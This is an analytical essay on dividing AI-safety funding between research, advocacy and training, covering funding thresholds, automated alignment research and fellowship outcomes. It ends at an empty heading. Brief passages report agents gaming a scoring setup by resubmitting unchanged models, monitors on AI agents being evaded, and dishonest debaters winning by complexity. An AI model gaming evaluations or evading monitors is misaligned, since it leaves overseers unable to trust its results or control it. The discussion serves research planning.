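The example adds up the four values as though each use worked alone, but research and advocacy often raise each other's value. Suppose a safety method has a 0.2 chance of working, and companies have a 0.3 chance of adopting it if it works. The chance of both is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Adding one percentage point to the chance that the method works raises this by 0.003, while adding one point to the chance of adoption raises it by 0.002.

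An extra point of technical success adds more here because technical success is less likely than adoption. But the points may not cost the same. If another point of technical success costs $15 million and another point of adoption costs $10 million, the two give the same gain per dollar. Progress on one side also makes each extra point on the other worth more. If researchers raised the chance that the method works to 0.4, an extra point of adoption would be worth 0.004, while an extra point of technical success would still be worth 0.003. Success in research would then give the donor a reason to move money towards advocacy.

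Dickens's argument that research reduces risk only through adoption is much stronger if companies won't adopt costly safety methods unless the law requires them to. Competition is some reason to expect this, since a company that delays a model for six months of testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. If companies adopt almost none of these methods without rules, even brilliant research will reduce risk very little until there are rules, so on this view the next dollar should go towards getting them. The argument also applies to policy research, since a well-drafted proposal changes nothing if no legislator takes it up.

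However, companies do adopt some methods unprompted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came partly from safety researchers and spread widely because it made models more useful. But it is unclear how much the method reduces the risk of catastrophe. Companies left to choose will favour methods that help sell products, and these may not be the ones that matter most for safety.

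Another problem with the claim is that companies may be unable to do what the rules require. A law that makes companies detect deception in their models achieves little if nobody can do it reliably. In the formula, raising the chance of adoption adds no value if the chance that the method works is zero. Research done before a law passes can give legislators something specific to demand and reduce the compliance costs that companies would otherwise cite against it.

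Some rules would reduce risk without any new method. A limit on the speed of AI development might help by giving people more time, even if every current research project failed. Multiplying the two chances would undervalue advocacy for such a limit. A donor's views on slowing AI down can therefore affect how the budget is divided more than any estimate of how well laboratories will comply with testing rules.

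The balance also depends on which methods the research will probably produce. If companies would adopt a cheap monitor 60% of the time without pressure, advocacy can raise adoption by at most 40 percentage points. If they would adopt an expensive safeguard only 5% of the time, advocacy can raise adoption by up to 95 points. Advocacy is therefore most valuable alongside research into safeguards that companies have good commercial reasons to avoid.

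### How funding bars move

A large funder cannot compare every research grant with every advocacy grant, but it can set one funding bar and tell each grantmaker to approve anything above it. If all the grantmakers use the same unit of value and estimate it well, the last grant funded in each area will be about equally good, and the money will be divided according to the rule above. In the invented example the bar is *λ*, so the bar for a $10 billion budget should be less than a sixth of the bar for a $1 billion budget.

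Two global health funders lowered their funding thresholds in 2026 for this reason. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that the charity evaluator sets its threshold at the level above which it expects to fund every opportunity it finds. As its funding forecasts rose, it cut the threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, which it estimated might add around $90 million in grants that year. Most of the programmes it funds still score well above the new threshold.

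Coefficient Giving made a larger cut to the bar for its global health and wellbeing work. The bar was roughly 2,000x in December 2025, and in July Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) put it at about 1,000x. At that level, each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a health programme, that means saving a year of healthy life for $100. Coefficient lowered the bar mainly because it expected more money in future from its largest funder and from others.

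At the same time, Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, an almost sixfold increase when its bar had fallen by half. Coefficient thinks GiveWell's returns curve is flatter than its own, meaning the value of each extra dollar falls more slowly. When a bar drops, uses with flatter curves can absorb more money before their marginal value falls to the new bar. The same happens with advocacy in the invented example, where its high *k* means that it gets no money in small budgets but its funding grows quickly in large ones.

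The two bars still did not match. Coefficient estimated that its new bar was equivalent to about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, while GiveWell's bar was 6 times the benchmark. By that estimate, the weakest grant GiveWell would approve did about a third more good per dollar than the weakest one Coefficient would approve. Coefficient said it would consider raising its bar or moving more money to GiveWell if GiveWell did not lower its own bar further. Coefficient also says its estimates have a substantial margin of error, and a gap of a third is small compared with the threefold disagreement over its riskier grants.

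A bar also depends on a forecast of how much money will be available, which may be wrong. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says its own bar rests on volatile asset prices and on guesses about how much of that wealth will soon go to global health and wellbeing. A funder that expects too much money will set its bar too low and fund weak projects, while one that expects too little will turn down projects it could have afforded. Choosing a bar is therefore tied to deciding when to spend.

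### Putting a price on risk reduction

Holding research and advocacy to the same funding bar requires a common unit. The obvious candidate is a reduction in the chance of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Funders sometimes measure this in basis points, each equal to 0.01 percentage points of risk. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, or a hundredth of a basis point.

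*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) collects several prices for a basis point of existential risk reduction, including NunoSempere's own estimates. He wrote it some years before publishing it, before the recent growth in AI wealth. Linchuan Zhang, answering a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, had suggested $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, or $1 million to $10 million per microdoom. Open Philanthropy had used a value of $200 trillion for saving the world, or $20 billion per basis point.

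| Estimate | Price per basis point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere's lower threshold | $5.4M | The field's money divided by the total risk |
| NunoSempere's estimate for technical research | $1.8M–$1.25B | Risk reduced and money spent by the AI safety community |
| Zhang | $100M–$1B | Gut feeling about available grants |
| NunoSempere's upper threshold | $3B | A vast international project that removes all the risk |
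| Open Philanthropy | $20B | Comparison with global health |

At Zhang's prices, $1 billion would reduce the risk by 1 to 10 basis points. Counting only people alive today, that is $125 to $1,250 per expected life saved, compared with about $3,500 for bednets. Bednets would be the better choice if reducing the risk by one basis point cost more than $2.8 billion.

The estimated value of reducing existential risk from AI can far exceed the cost. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that US policymakers assign to a life, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Avoiding a risk of one basis point (0.01%) is then worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion for the US population. This is an argument for society to spend much more on safety, and it applies equally to every method that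 would reduce the risk by the same amount.

A donor with a fixed budget should look for the cheapest risk reduction available, however much a basis point of it is worth. NunoSempere compares this to buying headphones. A good pair was worth $6,000 or more to him, but paying that much would have been foolish when he could buy excellent ones for under $500. Open Philanthropy's $20 billion figure helps when choosing between AI safety and global health, but it doesn't help much when choosing between research and advocacy, because a great many bad projects in either would meet that threshold.

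The lower threshold is the average amount the field could pay per basis point of risk reduction if it spent all its money to remove all the risk. A field with $10 billion and a 20% risk to eliminate could pay $5 million per basis point. With $100 billion, the threshold would rise to $50 million. NunoSempere suggests that funders should eagerly fund any opportunity that costs less than this threshold and quickly discard any that costs more than his upper one.

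The obvious objection is that the inputs are guesses. For his estimate of technical research, NunoSempere assumed that the AI safety community had reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, had between 300 and 10,000 members, and had worked for three to seven years per member so far. The top of the resulting price range is almost 700 times the bottom. SoGive, the organisation that commissioned the work, suspected that the risk reduction was larger, the community smaller and the careers shorter than he had assumed. Nobody can test these guesses by experiment, because there is only one world in which to try a strategy.

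Either kind of spending might even increase risk overall. NunoSempere points out that the community around AI safety helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warnings about powerful AI may have encouraged people to build it. If past work increased the risk, its total cost per basis point averted is meaningless. He counts only the benefits in his model because he considers technical research relatively harmless. Advocacy could also backfire, for instance by making lawmakers less willing to listen. A comparison will be biased if it subtracts possible harm from only one side.

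NunoSempere's upper and lower thresholds also differ by a factor of more than 500 in cost per basis point, and many proposals for both research and advocacy could plausibly fall between them. He considers it more practical to estimate intermediate results, such as useful research findings or contacts with policymakers, but a donor still has to decide how many contacts are worth one finding. The donor could ask several informed people to compare specific pairs, such as a working monitor for AI agents and a law requiring independent tests. Their answers would still be opinions, but the donor would see where they disagree.

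## What does more money buy in technical research?

A grant for technical research pays for people, computing and overhead (offices, administration and security). Computing includes processors for training and testing models, and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for using their models. Money for salaries achieves little if there is nobody suitable to hire, so the value of a very large grant depends on how many good researchers it can attract and how much of their work can be automated.

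In July 2026, Resolution announced a $160 million commitment from Coefficient Giving. Resolution is a nonprofit, founded that June, that works on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The commitment is around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

### What the large grants pay for

Coefficient has guaranteed only $108 million of the $160 million. Resolution will receive the other $52 million if its hiring goes well and it needs the computing. This protects Coefficient from paying for researchers who never arrive. At its launch, Resolution hoped to raise $100–150 million.

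Resolution's announcement doesn't give the grant's length or its split between pay, computing and overhead. Its earlier launch post set a target of 40 to 80 staff after two years. Suppose, for illustration, that Resolution has 60 staff throughout, each costing $500,000 a year, and overhead adds 20%. That would come to $36 million a year before computing, so the amount left for computing would depend on how long the grant lasts.

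| Per year (invented costs) | Grant lasts two years | Grant lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed money | $54M | $36M |
| Staff | $30M | $30M |
| Overhead | $6M | $6M |
| Left for computing | $18M | $0 |
| Conditional money | $26M | $17M |

Over two years, the conditional money could more than double the computing budget. Over three years, staff and overhead would use up the guaranteed money, so Resolution could buy computing only by meeting the conditions or hiring fewer people.

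Redwood Research's grant is for more than $70 million over two years. Redwood helped develop AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to misbehave. Coefficient Giving says it often encourages its strongest grantees to plan for more computing and for salaries that can attract top talent.

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main funders for FAR.AI, another research nonprofit: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a fund supported by the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum. FAR.AI plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. The money also pays for a technical governance team, at least 20 fellows a year and more workshops, so dividing $30 million by 15 new researchers, which gives $2 million each, overstates the cost of adding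 one. FAR.AI could also survive the loss of a funder more easily than Resolution, which started with Coefficient alone.

### Buying computing instead of researchers

Good researchers are scarce even where money is plentiful. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in the Anthropic study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than people to work on them. If AI agents can do part of the work, a donor can ease the shortage by paying for computing power.

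Resolution calls its version of this "semiautomated" research. People choose the questions and definitions and judge the results, while AI models do much of the mathematics and run experiments. The founders think this has become feasible because coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025 and models have begun to settle open mathematical problems. They want to combine theory with experiments because each can expose mistakes in the other. For example, a mathematical argument might imply that a training method will fail once a model becomes capable enough, and a small experiment could check whether the failure appears.

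Resolution expects most of its impact to come from successful automation, which will take a lot of tokens. It is preparing to raise at least ten times its initial target, or more than $1 billion, if early results are good. In principle, this one organisation could then absorb the donor's entire budget.

Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, told 80,000 Hours that spending on computing usually has strong diminishing returns, which is one reason he wants to fund several lines of research at once. If five independent lines each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. Ten lines raise it to 65%, so the second five add less than the first. Resolution's lines are not fully independent, because they would all suffer if automation worked badly.

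### How well do automated researchers work?

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published by Anthropic in August, tested whether AI agents could find ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with harmful requests).

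For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. Another AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and posted the result for the other agents to build on.

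The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that improved from 40% to 85% on a benchmark would have closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of this measure across three to five benchmarks, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

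Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues tried some methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and those methods still worked.

Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while proposals from six researchers closed an average of 20%.

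The agents had an advantage in that last comparison. They could try about 150 methods, learn from the scores and keep the best, whereas the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing how those ideas performed. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison, and they accept that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

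The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher would earn in eight hours. This leaves out the processors used for training and the human work of building the system and checking the benchmarks. Still, $1 million would cover the agents' time for about 1,000 such runs, far more than the number of safety problems that have good benchmarks.

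In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 chose its solution using the same audit that produced the 65% figure, so the result could partly reflect overfitting to that audit.

### The work that still needs people

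The agents succeeded at problems that people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures are too new or too rare to have benchmarks, and that others may appear only after an AI has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. They did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner titled the first version of the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

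Monitors also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score through random variation. Cheating produced none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as their best, but they note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Unintentional mistakes may be a bigger problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Training rewards AI models for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies find a system safe and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all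 ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 10% if they all rely on the same assumption.

Irving co-wrote the paper, so Resolution knows the risk in its own plan. It hopes theory will catch errors that experiments miss, but admits that automation may not work in time.

Checking therefore limits how far computing can replace people. A project might take a researcher 1,000 hours at $150 an hour, with 800 spent running experiments and 200 spent choosing the question and checking the answer. If agents do the 800 hours of experiments at $4 an hour, the cost falls from $150,000 to $33,200 and the researcher can complete five projects in the time one used to take. If AI-written work is harder to check and the 200 hours become 400, the researcher can complete only two and a half. In both cases people's time is still at least 90% of the cost, excluding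 processors, so better ways to check the agents' work would help much more than cheaper agents.

### Would AI companies pay for this anyway?

Anthropic's study also supports the objection that companies might do such research without donors' money. Anthropic has far more money than any nonprofit, has access to models before their release, and has published the software for others to use. Companies also have commercial reasons to fix deception and sycophancy, since customers dislike models that lie about their work. They do not generally publish their safety spending, much of which would be hard to separate from ordinary product development. If a company would have built a donor's monitor eight months later anyway, the donor has paid for eight months of extra protection.

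The reply is that companies concentrate on a narrow range of work. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies now say they want to do more theory but still aren't, for cultural and historical reasons. They trust experiments because experiments have worked well for them, even though today's models may be a poor guide to superintelligence. Resolution argues that safety researchers who join a company tend to get drawn into urgent work on current models. Its founders have an obvious interest in this argument, and Irving accepts that companies may build theory teams later.

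OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* makes a similar case for outside work. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund set up by the AI Security Institute, partly to support conceptual research that can be done outside the leading companies. OpenAI's grant is about a twentieth of Coefficient's commitment to Resolution, so it does not yet replace philanthropic funding.

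Independent funding can pay for work with no foreseeable product. For example, Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes a group that will try to create new theory for understanding minds. Independent funding can also pay people to look for reasons a company's plan might fail and to publish them. Resolution says it is staying independent partly because, if it finds only obstacles to alignment, it will be easier to raise the alarm from outside a company.

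One such obstacle concerns debate, a proposed method in which two AI models argue and a less capable judge decides who is right. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested this by having people argue over physics problems before a judge who had not seen the problems. A dishonest debater could win by making an argument so complicated that the honest debater suspected a flaw but couldn't find it. Irving says there is still no good solution. OpenAI paid for these experiments, so companies do sometimes fund research that exposes problems with their own methods. Independent funding is most useful where bad results would delay a product.

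### Could safety research make AI more dangerous?

Some safety research also makes AI more capable or easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example. Automated research carries a similar risk, because agents that can raise a safety score through repeated experiments could raise a coding score in much the same way.

If a nonprofit finds a technique that AI companies would soon have found themselves, it adds little to safety, because the companies would soon have gained the safety benefits too. This weakens a common defence of funding safety research that also advances capabilities, which is that companies spend so much on capabilities that a nonprofit can hardly speed them up. The defence works better for research that helps with safety much more than with capabilities, such as tests that reveal when a monitor fails.

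Resolution reviews its findings for possible misuse before publishing them and says it will do no large training runs. These precautions help, but a donor still has to weigh the remaining risk. Suppose a project reduces existential risk by one basis point through better safety methods but brings superintelligence forward by a week, and each week of lost preparation adds 0.4 basis points of risk. On net, the project reduces risk by 0.6 basis points. If it brought superintelligence forward by three weeks, it would increase risk overall. Nobody knows these numbers well, so it makes sense to demand a larger expected safety benefit from projects that would also help companies build stronger models.

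### Does extra money mostly raise pay?

The economist Austan Goolsbee examined a similar worry about US government spending in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). He found that a significant part of any increase in research spending went into higher wages, because most of the spending goes on pay and the supply of scientists responds slowly. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research such spending produces may be 30–50% too high. If so, a predicted 100 units of extra research would really be between 67 and 77, which is a substantial loss but still most of what was predicted.

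Higher wages also discouraged employers who received no government money from doing their own research. In AI safety, the employers most at risk are universities and small nonprofits. Resolution pays much more than they normally do, and admits that recruiting the same people may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. Its founding team came from the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a smaller alignment nonprofit. Suppose an organisation hires 20 researchers at $500,000 a year each, and 15 of them come from other safety groups. It spends $10 million a year to add five people to the field, or $2 million for each. The other 15 may still get more done in their new jobs, particularly if they work better together or have more computing power.

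The loss will probably be smaller than Goolsbee's estimate, for two reasons. Safety organisations can recruit from the much larger group of people who build AI systems, although Resolution says it won't match the shares that leading companies offer. They can also spend more of their money on computing. A nonprofit buys too little computing to affect the price, so this part of its budget buys as much as before. If pay rises by 30%, a $100 million grant spent entirely on existing kinds of staff buys what $77 million used to. If half goes on computing, the grant buys what $88 million used to. Training new researchers would also help, but it takes longer.

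### Has outside research changed the systems people use?

There is little public evidence that independent safety groups have changed deployed AI systems. Resolution's founders believe no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies build their most advanced models. FAR.AI says its research has influenced safety practices at major AI companies, but its funding announcement doesn't identify a specific change.

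AI control is a more promising case. Redwood pioneered it outside the large companies, and Irving now describes it as part of how those companies plan to monitor their models for bad behaviour. This suggests the idea caught on, though it doesn't show how much Redwood sped up its spread or whether the resulting monitors work well. Anthropic uses monitors on its own agents, but METR's tester got past them with modest effort.

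Universities provide a clearer example of adoption. In 2023 Stanford researchers published direct preference optimization, a simpler way to train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Meta used it the following year to train Llama 3, and Anthropic's automated researchers relied heavily on it to reduce power-seeking. It was probably adopted more because it was cheap and easy to use than because of concern about catastrophe. A donor who wants companies to adopt a safety method voluntarily should therefore pay for the engineering that makes it cheap to run, as well as for the original discovery.

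## When does training and recruiting people beat funding work directly?

When good researchers are scarce, extra money for research can leave employers bidding against each other for the same people. Training and recruitment increase the supply of researchers. The usual argument for funding them is that the spending has a multiplier effect, since each person who joins the field does years of work and may bring in others.

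Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, put numbers on this. Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will level off at 100,000. Recruiting 10 extra people puts it one day ahead, and it stays a day ahead until it stops growing. The gain is

(eventual size − current size) × time gained

or 90,000 people working for one extra day, which is about 250 years of work. Each of the 10 recruits is therefore worth about 25 years. If the movement were going to level off at 20,000, a recruit would be worth only two and a half years.

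The multiplier applies only if members drive the growth. Cotton-Barratt notes that when people join because of a new technology or political events, an extra member today may have much less long-term effect. Progress in AI has surely drawn many people to AI safety, so the multiplier probably overstates what a recruit adds there. He also advises discounting outreach by up to a factor of ten if it only signs up people who were already close to joining. In 2017 he added that large movements are harder to coordinate, so doubling the membership may add much less than double the value.

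The formula also includes work that people do decades from now. A donor who cares only about the next few years should replace the eventual size with the size at the deadline. In a field that grows 30% a year because its members recruit others, one extra person adds about 10 person-years of work within five years, twice what they could do alone. Within two years they add only 2.6, not much more than the two they could do alone.

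### Training compared with salaries

Suppose $1 million can either pay five researchers $200,000 each for a year or train 25 people at $40,000 each. Suppose also that five of the 25 enter the field only because of the training, and that they start work after a year.

| Invented example | Pay researchers | Train people |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years within two years | 5 | 5 |
| Researcher-years within five years | 5 | 20 |
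| Five-year cost, including salaries | $1M | $5M |
| Cost per researcher-year over five years | $200,000 | $250,000 |

Training people beats funding work directly only when people, rather than money, are scarce. Over five years, training seems four times as good only if salaries are left out. The new researchers' 20 years of work cost $4 million in salaries, which brings the cost of each researcher-year to $250,000, including training. A donor who can hire equally good people for $200,000 a year should do that instead.

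In general, each researcher-year costs

salary + cost per trainee ÷ (share who enter because of the programme × years each works)

If only 5% of trainees enter the field because of the programme, instead of 20%, the cost per additional researcher rises to $400,000. That could still be a bargain in a field that has run out of people to hire. In the earlier example, where a donor attracted researchers by raising pay across the field, each additional researcher cost $1.3 million a year.

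The comparison changes if somebody else pays the salaries. When an AI company or a government hires the trainees, the donor spends only $50,000 per researcher-year, but the employer decides what they work on. If nobody hires them, the donor has spent $1 million for no researcher-years.

### An early attempt to measure the value of training

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and field-building, has published models of what training and recruiting programmes achieve. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The research must be as relevant to safety as work on adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them).

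The model adjusts each year of a participant's career for role, ability, topic, productivity, the chance of leaving AI, and delay. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student counts as a tenth of a scientist. Research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, so a year of work eight years from now is worth about a sixth as much as a year of work today. The benefit of a programme is the total of these adjusted years with the programme minus the total without it.

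In a simplified example from CAIS, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates who would otherwise have worked on topics irrelevant to safety. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. That gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) per student and 11.6 in all, or 58 per $1 million, before adjusting for delay.

CAIS applied the full model to student programmes and to events for professionals, and compared both with paying a talented researcher directly.

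| Use of the money | Cost | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9M | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 19 |
| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 140 |
| One research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 340 |
| Prize competition for professionals | $65,000 | 390 |
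| Workshop at a major conference | $110,000 | 3,300 |
| Social event at a major conference | $5,200 | 29,000 |

On these figures, undergraduate stipends did twice as much good per dollar as paying a scientist, while the Atlas Fellowship did about a thirty-sixth as much. The social event scored highest because it cost about $15 per person and CAIS assumed that it would slightly shift the later research of many established scientists. A large donor could not spend much this way, because even $1 million would pay for almost 200 such events and there are few major conferences.

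CAIS described its inputs as first-pass guesses, and it had run several of the programmes itself. A programme's estimated impact could differ by a factor of 1,000 between two plausible views of which research topics matter. The models give no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so a donor cannot use them to choose between field-building and advocacy. They are useful mainly for showing that cost per participant, and how much a programme changes what people go on to do, can matter more than how impressive the participants are.

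### What happens to people who finish a programme?

Several programmes now publish figures on where their graduates work, but none has published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes and found that none had a control group or followed up rejected applicants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome.

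| Programme | Its own claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security | Many might have done so anyway |
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni have gone on to work in the field | Appears only in recruitment posts |
| Talos Fellowship | 70% of alumni (58 of 83) | Appears only in a donation appeal |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months | No definition or method |

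BlueDot, which runs short courses, has more than 10,000 alumni. A quarter of them would be about 2,500 people, roughly as many as work full-time in all of AI safety. So "impactful roles" must include a lot of work outside AI safety, or the 25% must describe only some of the graduates.

Older figures from BlueDot's 2022 alignment course are more informative. The course offered 342 places at a cost of £440 per student. The share of participants working on AI safety later rose from 5% to 37%, an increase of 105 people. The course was probably directly responsible for about 20 of them, at a cost of roughly £7,500 each. Even if the true number were only two, the cost would be £75,000 each, well below the $200,000 per entrant in the invented example. A cheap course can therefore be worth funding even if nearly all the graduates who enter the field would have done so without it.

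MATS is more intensive. Each fellow in its summer 2026 programme was due to receive a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks, a cost of at least $27,000 per fellow before housing, meals, travel and staff. Over four years it has taken 446 fellows, and about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. MATS found that, about five months after the programme, 61% of those who had stayed on for its spring 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety. MATS and ARENA, which trains research engineers, both include limitations in their reports, and Thomas-Walters found that the figures in these reports are more modest than those in other programmes' advertising.

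Selection could explain much of this success. An analysis of applications to MATS counted about 2,200 applicants for 120 offers in summer 2026. People selected from such a large pool would often have done well without the programme. Successful alumni are also more likely to answer surveys, and fewer than half answered the one Thomas-Walters examined. In that survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. She takes this as a sign that many would have entered the field anyway, but they may have been willing to work unpaid because the programme offers mentoring they can't get elsewhere.

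Ryan Kidd of MATS responded that its main aim is to get talented people into the field faster, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. This aim is reasonable, but it justifies spending less per researcher than bringing in people who would otherwise never have joined. If a $40,000 programme brings a researcher in six months early, it adds half a researcher-year, at a rate of $80,000 per researcher-year before salary. In a 2024 MATS survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

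A placement may also add nobody to the field if the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. When MATS alumni explained in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Better skills increase what the field can do. A stronger CV may only move one candidate ahead of another, though it still saves employers some of the work of finding good candidates, which is valuable when managers have little time to recruit.

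Thomas-Walters proposes a cheap way to measure a programme's effect. Programmes already score their applicants, so they could compare those who just got in with those who just missed out, and check 18 months later how many in each group work full-time on AI safety. If 60% of those admitted did and 45% of the near misses did, the programme's effect would be 15 percentage points, and at $40,000 a place each additional worker would cost about $267,000. Dividing the cost by the 60% who found jobs would give a misleading $67,000. Most cohorts are small, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

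Such a study would not measure the effect on the best participants, who may account for most of a programme's value. But extra places go to applicants near the cutoff, so the near-miss comparison is the right one for a donor who funds those places. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail, but it has not published the results.

Some graduates of training programmes may make the problem worse. In the 2025 discussion of *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Michael Dickens pointed out that about 10% of MATS alumni work on making AI more capable, and the campaigner Holly Elmore suggested that the return could be negative. Suppose that, of 100 alumni, 80 work on safety, 60 of whom would have done so anyway, and 10 work on capabilities, none of whom would have done so otherwise. The programme then adds 20 safety workers and 10 capabilities workers,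 and it does net harm if each capabilities worker does more than twice as much damage as each safety worker does good.

### Are there too many junior researchers?

Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact estimated in October 2026 that 2,000 to 3,000 people work full-time on making AI go well. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships this year. The fellowships would therefore produce about as many graduates in one year as the field has full-time workers. Some people attend several programmes, so the actual number of graduates is lower, but the field would still have to grow extremely fast to employ most of them.

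Introductory training has grown quickly too. According to its published history, BlueDot Impact had 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, then trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. Most of these students will not become full-time safety workers.

Even with all these graduates, employers say they can't find the people they need. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. The organisations therefore hire very selectively, and promising candidates can't get in.

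This shortage limits how much spending on training can achieve. A MATS cohort has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so doubling it would require roughly 100 more mentors. Mentoring a fellow for two hours a week over 12 weeks may take just 24 hours, but supervising a new employee takes far longer. If a research lead can manage five juniors and already has five, training another 25 people adds nothing to that team's output. Hiring a second lead would make room for five of them.

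The fellowships also train few people for jobs outside research. The Counterfactual, a newsletter, published a complaint that they are "over-optimized for researchers" and neglect operations managers, recruiters, communicators and fundraisers. About seven fellowships serve people outside research, and they expect around 300 graduates in 2026 across many kinds of role. Senior people in the field say the hardest roles to fill are those that involve running projects and managing staff, along with founder and grantmaker roles.

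Funders have started to respond. The Generator Residency, a programme for people in such roles, planned to take 15 to 30 residents in its first cohort this summer. That is much smaller than the research fellowships, though a good operations manager can free several researchers from administrative work. Coefficient's Project Tailwind offers founders of new safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million, according to Manifund. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* describes a placement that includes helping founders of research organisations with strategy, hiring and finding a co-founder. In September, BlueDot took over Coefficient's funding for people changing careers.

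The Horizon and Talos fellowships already provide a route into government and European policy work. Dickens accepts that Horizon is good at placing talented people in important positions, but he doubts that they will necessarily use those positions to reduce existential risk. A funder would have to look at what former fellows have written or changed, because placement rates don't measure how fellows use their positions.

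80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues that even people well suited to technical or policy research should consider building the field instead. The shortage of senior people is a reason both for and against doing so. An experienced researcher who leaves to run a fellowship may help dozens of newcomers, but those newcomers then have one fewer potential supervisor when they look for jobs.

### How short timelines change the ranking

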